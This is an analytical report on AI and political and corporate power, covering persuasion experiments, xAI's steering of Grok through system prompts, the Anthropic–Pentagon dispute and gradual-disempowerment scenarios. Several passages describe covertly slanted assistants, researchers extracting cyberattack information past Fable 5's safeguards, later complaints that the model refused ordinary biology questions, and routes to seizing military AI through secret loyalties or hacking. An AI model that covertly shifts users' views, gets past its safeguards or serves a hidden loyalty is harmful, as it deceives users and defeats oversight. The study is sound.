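The British government's AI Security Institute supported a test of whether AI models can persuade people better than experts can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model (typically for about 14 minutes), and rated it again. Nobody told participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

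| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and an AI model increased it by 21.3 pence.

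AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

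Before calling this power over beliefs, Lukes would want to know who exercised it, what people would otherwise have believed, and which of their interests suffered. The agents here were the researchers, who told the models what to argue. The control group provides far better evidence of what people would otherwise have believed than Gaventa could find in his Appalachian valley. But nobody showed that participants lost anything by changing their minds about a policy, and some may have ended up better informed.

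The experiments therefore demonstrate a capacity to persuade that belongs to whoever instructs the model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could benefit from this capacity even if every political campaign had equal access to it, because a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. If the best model would not argue for a campaign's position, that campaign would have to rely on its human debaters.

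### A writing assistant with opinions

Persuasion is harder to notice when it comes from a tool that finishes people's sentences than when it comes from a debater. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, and the others used an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side.

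Afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. On the full scale of answers, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, both small effects. Few participants noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

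Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found in two experiments with 2,582 people that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted participants' attitudes. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards did not reduce the shift. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that a chatbot persuaded people less if they had read that it was biased against their own party. A suspicion that fits people's existing loyalties may protect them better than a general warning.

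*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that such an assistant influences people through its selection of ideas. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could choose only from those the assistant showed them. This resembles the agenda control that Bachrach and Baratz described in city politics, except that the agenda is one person's list of things to say.

In these experiments too, the researchers chose the slant. Jakesch and colleagues note that a commercial model might be slanted by accident. By Lukes's test for drug companies, its supplier would still be exercising power if it could have discovered the slant. It is harder to identify which of the user's interests is affected. A slightly more favorable view of social media does a person very little harm, though most people would want to know that their writing software had been influencing their views.

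### Grok's changing answers

The clearest documented case of an owner steering a model's answers is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also replies publicly to people on the social network X. Like other developers, xAI gives its model a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives along with each user's question.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the line. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted, when users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific answer on a political topic. The company then started publishing its prompts.

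In early July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and mainly blamed other instructions that had led the chatbot to copy the tone of extremist posts. That same week, a user pointed out that Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to fix the answer, and the next day Grok named low fertility rates instead. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and found that xAI's changes between May and July moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left.

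The agent in this case is easy to identify, even though xAI never named the person who changed the prompt in May. We also know what Grok would otherwise have said about threats to civilisation, because it had answered the day before. Users had an interest in the model's best reading of the evidence, and that interest suffered if they got its owner's opinion without being told. But nobody measured whether readers changed their minds, and the replies about South Africa were so out of place that they probably convinced few people.

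No single case yet provides all the evidence Lukes requires. The experiments measured beliefs but didn't involve a company pursuing its own ends. At xAI, an owner did intervene, but nobody measured the effect on users' beliefs. xAI could settle the matter by randomly assigning users to versions of Grok with the old and new prompts, then asking them about their beliefs some months later. An outsider would have to build an imitation of Grok to run this experiment.

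Lazar thinks chatbots may exercise power themselves. On his account, a system very likely has power if it can substantially affect people, could act differently, and is not under anyone's effective control. Grok does not clearly meet the last condition, because xAI could change Grok's answers overnight. Grok's posts about Hitler suggest that xAI's control was poor, but xAI is still the right one to blame for the posts because it could withdraw Grok's instructions.

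### Can't people just use another chatbot?

Rival chatbots often give conflicting answers, and anyone who dislikes one can switch to another within a minute. This is a good argument against the claim that a single company already controls what people think. When Grok's answers started mentioning South Africa, users noticed within hours, and other companies' models were unaffected.

The option to switch chatbots limits a company's influence less when the slant is subtle, because people won't leave over something they haven't noticed. Outsiders have trouble checking for subtle slants, since providers reveal little about how they configure their models or how often they change them, as *Playing with the dials of belief* points out. Some people also never chose the model. Someone reading a discussion on X sees the answers Grok gave to others, and a nurse uses whatever model her hospital has bought.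 Switching wouldn't help if all the leading models shared a slant because their developers trained them on similar text, but Guzzini would call that governance rather than any company's power.

Short experiments also overstate lasting effects. Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions within minutes of the writing task. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from their political experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on new donations either.

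Even 1.9 points may overstate the effect in ordinary life, where few people would spend 14 minutes on a political argument without being paid. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

Lazar observes that small effects can still decide a close contest. Suppose 10 million voters use the same chatbot and it changes the vote of one in 200. If those 50,000 people each switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 100,000 votes. An equally popular chatbot with the opposite slant would cancel this out. The danger therefore depends on how many people rely on one supplier as well as on how persuasive its model is.

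### Is there a fourth face of power?

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that AI has created a fourth face of power beyond Lukes's three dimensions, which works by acting on forecasts before anyone has made a visible decision. A system predicts events, ranks which ones matter, puts resources and default rules in place, and intervenes automatically once certain conditions hold. By the time a doctor, trader or voter decides something, many of the options are already gone.

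Triage software could work like this if it forecast which patients would miss their appointments next month and gave their places to others. The patients might never learn that they had been in line for a place, so they would not know they had a reason to complain.

This problem is serious, but it probably does not need a new category. Bachrach and Baratz's concept of nondecisions already covers demands that nobody gets to voice, and Strange's concept of structural power covers options that disappear. Insurers turned away customers they expected to be expensive long before they had computers. Tumin and Edelmann would need a case that the other three faces of power miss to establish a fourth. Their paper is a conceptual outline without new data, and it does not provide such a case. Some of their examples, such as self-driving cars that change route in traffic, involve no obvious power over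 anybody.

Tumin and Edelmann note that in Gary the weaker party did the guessing, whereas with pre-emptive power the stronger party guesses what the weaker one will do and acts first. AI makes it practical to make such guesses about millions of people. Tumin and Edelmann say that the systems themselves exercise this influence once they are running, but they also trace the systems' goals and thresholds back to the people and companies that set them.

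Acting on forecasts also prevents anyone from collecting the evidence that Lukes would need. If the software gives away a patient's appointment because it predicts she won't come, the hospital can't tell whether the forecast was wrong. It could test the forecasts by ignoring them for a small random group of patients and counting how many turn up. If most of them do, the default has kept people from seeing a doctor for no good reason, and patients can raise this with the hospital that used it and the supplier that set it.

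## Does physical force still have the last word?

A supplier may set a hospital's defaults, but police can enter the building where it keeps its machines, and its executives can go to prison. Its contracts are also worth little if no court will uphold them. Realists conclude that structural power lasts only while whoever commands the police and soldiers permits it. Thomas Hobbes similarly wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are only words. Strange granted that force decides in the last resort. Armed men could still drive a pope from Rome, so Mann's distinction between military and other power doesn't remove this dependence on force.

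But a government may "permit" a company to act either because it has no objection or because the consequences of stopping the company would be worse than it is willing to accept. In the second case, the company has some power over the government, even though only the government has armed force.

### The police behind a contract

Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, thought that market power had always rested on force. His article *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) disputes the idea that in a free market the government merely keeps the peace. Hale uses the example of someone who needs food. No law forbids him to eat, but nearly all food belongs to somebody, and the law forbids taking it without the owner's consent, however peacefully. The owner wants money, which a person without property can usually get only by working for someone who owns property,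 on terms that the employer accepts. If he takes a loaf instead, the police will come. So the employer's power over him depends partly on police whom the employer doesn't pay or command.

Workers have some of this power too, because they can withhold their labour and the law protects them from anyone who tries to force them to work. Hale thought that each side coerces the other and that the law largely determines how strong each side is. He wanted people to argue openly about how the law distributes power, and did not mean his description as a condemnation.

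Hale uses "coercion" more broadly than this report does, but his main point doesn't depend on the word. If we count the police who protect a company's property, no company has ever ruled without force. A more useful question is whether a company can rule without force *of its own*, relying on the force the state provides to every owner.

An AI supplier needs less physical force than a baker who has to guard his bread, because it can cut off a customer such as a hospital remotely. It still needs the law to keep intruders out of its data centres and to stop employees from selling copies of the model.

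Realists can therefore use Hale's argument to show that a state can restrain a company by withdrawing legal protection, which is easier than using soldiers. A legislature that dislikes the supplier's thirty-day clause can declare such clauses void, and courts will then stop enforcing them. But a government that withdraws legal protection from one company may frighten others that rely on the same protection, and it needs those companies to keep investing.

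### Why a government might hold back

In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how a market economy can punish a government without anyone organising the punishment. Private companies decide how much to invest and whom to hire. If a new tax or regulation makes investment less attractive, they invest less, and the resulting unemployment hurts the government that introduced it. Each company is only looking after its own business, and may not even be trying to change the policy.

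The sociologist Fred Block explained in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977) why officials would respond to this even if they disliked business. They need tax revenue to run the state and a healthy economy to stay in office, and both depend on business confidence. Block thought this constraint loosened in wars, when the government directs much of the economy and can count on patriotic support, and in depressions, when there is less investment left to lose.

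The mechanism works in five steps:

1. Officials consider a measure that a company or its investors would dislike.
2. They predict that some investment will shrink or go elsewhere.
3. They expect this to reduce jobs and tax revenue.
4. They expect voters to blame them.
5. They weaken the measure or never propose it.

The company does not have to lobby anyone, or even know that officials considered the measure. Crenson found something similar in Gary, except that here officials fear the market's reaction as well as a particular company's.

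From outside, a government that holds back out of fear looks the same as one that agrees with the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a new AI safety rule at 10. It thinks there is a 60% chance that a company will respond by building a planned data centre abroad, a loss the government puts at 20. The expected loss is 12, so the rule's net value is −2 and the government drops it. A neighbouring government also rejects the rule, but because it thinks the rule is bad policy, worth −2 even if nobody leaves.

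Telling them apart requires changing the risk. Once the company has built the data centre and can't easily move it, the chance of losing it might fall to 20%. The expected loss is then 4, so the frightened government gains 6 by passing the rule, while the neighbour still has no reason to pass it. Real cases are harder to tell apart, partly because officials who repeatedly tell voters that a rule would lead to job losses may come to believe the rule is bad.

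The theory can also explain too much. The US Congress passed strong laws on clean air and workplace safety in 1970 over the objections of many companies. David Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American business loses more political battles when the economy is doing well and the public takes growth for granted. This is compatible with Lindblom's mechanism, but it means the threat of lost investment is often too weak to stop a government.

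Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen identify another source of protection, which they call platform power, in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020). Some platforms, meaning companies whose digital services connect large numbers of people, matter far more to their users than they do as employers. A politician who restricts such a platform risks angering people who rely on it every day. The company doesn't need to campaign, because politicians can guess how users will react.

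Uber does sometimes campaign. In 2015, when New York's mayor wanted to limit the number of Uber cars, the company added a feature to its app showing customers the long waits it said his plan would cause. The city dropped the plan but imposed a cap in 2018, after concern grew about congestion and drivers' pay. Culpepper and Thelen expect such reversals because they think platform power weakens when an issue makes people think as citizens instead of consumers.

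### Ant Group loses its share sale

Ant Group's case in China is a hard test of this protection. The company runs Alipay, a payment app that had about a billion users in 2020. In November of that year it was due to sell about $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what was set to be the largest share sale up to then. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that excessive regulation was holding back innovation.

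On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules that would require online lenders like Ant to put up at least 30% of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. Only about 2% of the loans Ant had arranged were on its own books. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, and Ant halted the Hong Kong part as well.

Ma then disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, the online retailer he had also founded, about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position, and ordered Ant to reorganise under the central bank's supervision. In 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and regulators fined the company and its subsidiaries about $1 billion. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, down from more than $300 billion before the sale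 collapsed.

When the Chinese state suspended Ant's IPO, it could also have nationalised the company, imprisoned Jack Ma or closed Alipay, but it did none of these. Alipay kept working as before, so users had little reason to defend the company. That makes the case a weak test of platform power, especially because Chinese users can't vote their leaders out. Still, it may be significant that the government hurt Ant's owners without disrupting the service that a billion people used.

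Alibaba's shares fell about 8% in New York on the day of the suspension. Over the next two years, a wider campaign against technology companies helped cut their market value by more than $1 trillion. In 2022, with growth slowing, Chinese leaders promised to support platform companies, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with entrepreneurs. This pattern fits Lindblom's theory. But Covid lockdowns and a property slump also hurt growth, and officials may have eased the campaign because the companies had submitted.

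Chinese regulators had a legitimate reason to worry about Ant, since banks would have borne most of the losses if its borrowers defaulted. But whatever the regulators' motive, realists are right that Ant had no means of resisting. It was one of the most widely used financial companies in the world, and it lost its share sale within ten days of its founder's speech. If lost investment restrained the Chinese government, it did so only after the government had got most of what it wanted.

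### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War) took place in a country with independent courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out its history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and warfare.

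Anthropic had less control over the department than the AI supplier has over the hospital. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would label it a supply chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the department from working with it. Or the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private companies in the interest of national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

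Lin found these threats hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. They make more sense as two ways of getting the same concession. If the department had only stopped buying Claude, it would have been refusing to deal, which Lin agreed it was free to do. Cutting Anthropic off from other customers went much further. Those customers had been free to buy Claude, so this was a threat when compared with what normally happens.

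Amodei refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* notes that Hegseth also expected Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a step the United States normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

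### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations separately. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no hearing beforehand, and had exceeded the defence secretary's powers under one of the laws. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), Lin made her earlier temporary order against the government permanent and refused to delay it even briefly.

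The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, declined in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed the financial risk to one company against interfering with military procurement during the war with Iran. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

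Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, and read the law as not requiring the company to have bad intentions. The majority also thought the department had acted because negotiations failed, and found no causal link to Anthropic's public criticism. The courts therefore disagreed about why the department had acted, as well as applying different laws. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in a dissent quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, denied that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law meant.

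The department has a reasonable argument for its position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

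On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant this one because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the designation stands, so the department can remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

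### Punishment without compliance

The department punished Anthropic but did not get what it had asked for. On 20 November Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, complained on CNBC that the company still wouldn't allow the uses the department needed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In Dahl's terms, the threat hardly changed the probability that Anthropic would agree, so the department's power over it on this issue was close to zero. Its power over other suppliers may be greater. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the department was apparently trying to intimidate them as well, but nobody has shown how many changed their terms as a result.

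Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that the company still raised about $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November. The shares were falling when Michael spoke the next morning, but they had already dropped from $111.50 to $97.17 on their first day, so that morning's fall is poor evidence that the label frightened investors.

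The dispute also hurt the department, which began removing a model whose performance its own officials had praised, yet still used Claude to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. Contractors now have to find where their products use Claude, including in software they bought.

The government did not use the Defense Production Act, seize the model or arrest anyone. It also retreated from the ban on all business with Anthropic. According to Lawfare, a government lawyer said at a hearing that this ban was no longer part of the case. Lindblom's mechanism could explain the retreat. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic and also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so a total ban would have made them choose between the two. But the ban was legally weak, and Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. Without internal documents, one can't tell whether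 officials feared the economic damage, expected to lose in court, or had never meant the announcement literally.

Block expected business to have less power over a government at war. This helps explain the timing of the rulings, since the appeals judges twice relied on the war with Iran when they sided with the department. But the war began after the quarrel had started, so it can't explain why Hegseth made his threats.

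Anthropic's main protection came from another part of the American state. Lin's order carried the same authority as any other court order, and officers could ultimately enforce it. The company was using what Hale called borrowed force against the executive branch. Realists who talk about "whoever commands the police" assume that one person commands them. In China, by contrast, no court seriously threatened to reverse the decision on Ant.

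### Who switched off Fable 5?

In June 2026 Anthropic complied with an American government order within hours. The company had released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June, with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Amazon researchers then used it to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that an American official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

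The US government ordered the suspension, but the order did not cover American users. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, and says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to do this to be sure of complying. That is plausible, since the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and Anthropic would have needed to determine the nationality of every user, including people who reached the models through other companies' software.

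The Tech Portal's *US Govt asks Anthropic to cut access for its latest Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected to the order, arguing that a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic still obeyed, and then negotiated. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the government lifted the controls. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the safeguards Anthropic had added, which block some questions about cybersecurity and pass them to a weaker model. Customers began to get Fable 5 back on 1 July.

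Hundreds of millions of potential users did not protect the company in any obvious way. But Culpepper and Thelen's theory is about users who depend on a service, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. When Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it refused ordinary questions about biology and restricted their coding, and it was Anthropic that had to promise improvements. A government that suspended a model after hospitals had relied on it for three years would probably face much more public anger.

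The order did the American government little harm at home. It may have done more abroad, where governments already wanted to depend less on American technology. The government also held back. It did not restrict Anthropic's older models, it allowed selected government organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and it ended the controls once it had the safeguards it wanted.

The order to suspend Fable 5 probably succeeded where Hegseth's ultimatum had failed because it required a company to stop doing something. Officials can easily check whether a model is offline, and a company that ignores such an order risks prosecution. The Pentagon, by contrast, wanted continuing service from people who objected to how it might use their product. Even if it had compelled Anthropic to supply Claude, it would still have depended on Anthropic's engineers to train and update the next version. The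 appeals court accepted that the department could reasonably fear what Anthropic might build into its models, and compulsion would hardly have removed that fear.

### Whose soldiers?

All three confrontations involved a government with authority over the company's headquarters. Most governments have no such authority over the leading AI companies. Danish police can raid a data centre in Denmark but not one in Virginia. If an American company withdraws the software it supplies to a Danish hospital, there may be nothing in Denmark worth seizing.

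*Architectures of AI* (Hammond-Errey, 2026) argues that American technology companies can coerce or influence smaller states even in decisions about war, including by withdrawing services during a conflict. For example, in September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to the coast of Crimea, apparently for an attack by naval drones on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk refused, and Ukraine could not use its several hundred thousand soldiers to force a company in the United States to provide the service.

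This was a refusal to deal, and Ukraine lost no existing service in that area. Musk later said that American sanctions on Russia had also barred him from providing the connection without Washington's permission. If so, the American government could have changed the outcome. Realists can fairly say that a state with soldiers still had authority over SpaceX, but it was the United States, not Ukraine, whose forces needed the connection.

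## Would more capable AI make rule without force easier?

SpaceX could refuse Ukraine's request, but it still needed engineers to run its satellites. The American government also needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. More capable AI might do much of these people's work. Several writers fear that whoever controlled it would then have little reason to listen to anyone else.

### Defences against a leader who never attacks

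Discussions of AI and security often focus on the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attack and protection. Scholars usually measure it by how much each side has to invest to win. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the idea to computer security and cites Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's finding that extra investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when both invest little and the defender when both invest a lot.

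An example with invented numbers explains why. Suppose a hospital's software has ten flaws, and AI lets the hospital and a criminal gang each find k of them at random. The hospital repairs the ones it finds. On average, the gang still has this many flaws to exploit:

k × (10 − k) / 10

On average, the attacker finds 0.9 flaws that the hospital misses if each side finds one of the ten, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten. Better search tools therefore make the hospital less safe at first and safer later if it repairs the flaws it finds, but they only make it easier to attack if it repairs nothing.

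*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use "offense-defense balance" to mean how likely attacks are, how much damage they do, or how easily one side can coerce the other. It argues that a single verdict on which side is ahead would probably not be very useful.

The supplier with the thirty-day clause does not need to attack anything, because the hospital gave it the connection and the contract lets it end the service. Perfect security would not make it easier for the hospital to leave. Strong defences could also help the supplier by making it harder for rivals to steal its model or for a foreign government to disable its data centres. If AI made every computer system more secure, a leader's structural power might last longer.

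### Two claims about an AI leader

An AI leader might dominate others through structural power alone, because they depend on its systems and can't hold it accountable. It might also turn structural power into force, for example by supplying the software that controls an army's drones. Writers often conflate these claims, although they need different evidence.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, tells a fictional story that involves both structural power and the capacity for direct coercion. A company called Apex AI takes the lead in 2029 and gets three of the nine seats on a council that controls American AI development. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's AI-generated economic models predict disaster, and the attempt fails. By 2035, executives at the two companies could seize the council outright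 but don't need to.

The merger episode involves agenda control and influence over beliefs, but no weapons. The ending is harder to classify because, if the other council members know that the executives could take over, they may be yielding to an implied threat of force. In that case, the story is no longer an example of rule without force.

80,000 Hours also describes ways for a small group to gain control of an army. The group could train military AI to obey one official instead of the law, build a secret loyalty into the systems, or hack them. The offence-defence balance matters a great deal here because it affects whether the hacking works and whether anyone could fight back. Even if the army prevented all of this, hospitals would still depend on their supplier. That supplier would have no soldiers, however many thousands of hospitals depended on it. Merchants who lent to kings discovered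 that paying for an army did not put them in command of it.

### Why rulers have needed people

Both claims become more plausible if AI leaders no longer need much human help. The argument has five steps:

1. Rulers and owners have needed many people to cooperate with them.
2. AI could do the work of those people.
3. People would then lose the leverage they get from being able to refuse.
4. Companies, governments and individuals would adopt AI voluntarily, so nobody would have to impose it.
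5. Whoever controlled the AI would no longer have to answer to everyone else.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the first four steps. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need encouraged governments to educate people and give them political rights. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its secret police with people who might disobey.

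An attempted coup in Germany shows how much refusing to cooperate can matter. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. The elected government fled, but workers went on a general strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused him money. He gave up within five days. AI systems that ran the trains, processed payments and carried out a ministry's work might have kept him in office longer.

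Owners have also needed people to work for them. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. An organisation of that size has to persuade its staff that its work is at least acceptable.

Emerson's account of dependence explains the third step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general strike would do a government 80 units of harm and meeting the strikers' demands would do it 30, so the government gives in. If automation reduces the harm from a strike to 20, the government refuses, even though the strikers are as united as before and want the same thing.

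The fourth step could happen without a conspiracy. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep people in charge of every decision to lose business to companies that don't, and states to automate for fear of falling behind rivals. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, so fewer people can do it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Such a team could win because it is faster, even if its human members mostly follow the assistant and its work reflects their values less.

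Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, list "human redundancy" and "technological dependency" as separate ways in which a small group's power could become permanent. A hospital, for example, can depend completely on its triage software and still be unable to operate without its nurses. The software's supplier already has structural power over that hospital, so this kind of power requires much less automation than replacing an army would.

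The fifth step also needs more support than the others. In the scenario that most worries Kulveit and colleagues, people hand one decision after another to AI systems until nobody is in charge. Guzzini would call this governance. The outcome would be bad for almost everyone, perhaps including the owners of AI companies, but it would be domination by an AI leader only if some person or organisation could still change it.

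### Where the argument could fail

Competition between AI leaders could stop any one of them from becoming indispensable. 80,000 Hours accepts that power may stay distributed, especially if automating AI research does not give one developer a runaway lead. *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats the distribution of gains from automation as a hard economic question, and cites an argument that AI is not a natural monopoly (a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several). But competition protects customers better than it protects workers. A hospital records clerk loses her job whichever of five suppliers wins the contract, and she may lose it sooner if competition is fiercer.

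Open-weight models limit what the hospital's supplier can demand, but they also make it cheaper to replace the clerk.

Governments could tax AI and give the money to people who lose their wages. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax based on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. It argues that governments should pass the tax early, because a government that already depended on AI companies for its income would have less reason to care about its citizens. It compares such a government to rentier states, which get most of their income from resources such as oil.

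*Token Taxes* is wrong that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on their citizens, but give them little say over who governs. Oil wealth does not always leave citizens with so little say. Norway was a democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969 and still is one, and the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) found no general tendency for oil income to make countries less democratic over time. This gives some support to taxing AI early, while voters still have other kinds of leverage.

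Payments funded by a tax would replace people's income but not the leverage they had from earning it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such a tax "shifts the burden" from the economy to the state. The government can threaten to stop the payments, and people who live on them have little to withhold in return. Whether that is dangerous depends on how well elections and courts work without that leverage.

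The limits of robotics also matter, because software can rank a hospital's patients but can't wash them or change their dressings. When AI does the other work, people with physical skills may gain leverage. A strike by the few dozen electricians who maintain a data centre could then stop far more work than it would today. However, force may be easier to automate than care. A drone can kill someone without being able to lift a patient, so a government might stop needing many of its soldiers before hospitals stop needing nurses. Governments would probably need humans for longer to occupy cities or arrest people without killing them.

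The available evidence suggests that most of this automation has not happened. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of American national income has been around 60% for over a century, though nearly all of that period came before modern AI. In 2026, most American firms still reported that they did not use AI. AI could nonetheless have already replaced most beginners in a particular occupation without much effect on these national figures.

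Forecasts of AI progress are not much help here. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, their date for automating all occupations was 2116. The questions are closely related, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming, sometimes only implicitly, that AI progress will continue without interruption.

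Stable wages would not refute the argument either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. They then collapse before automation is complete. A more direct test is how long hospitals, ports and ministries can keep running when their staff walk out. If that time grows from days to months, workers have lost leverage, regardless of their pay.

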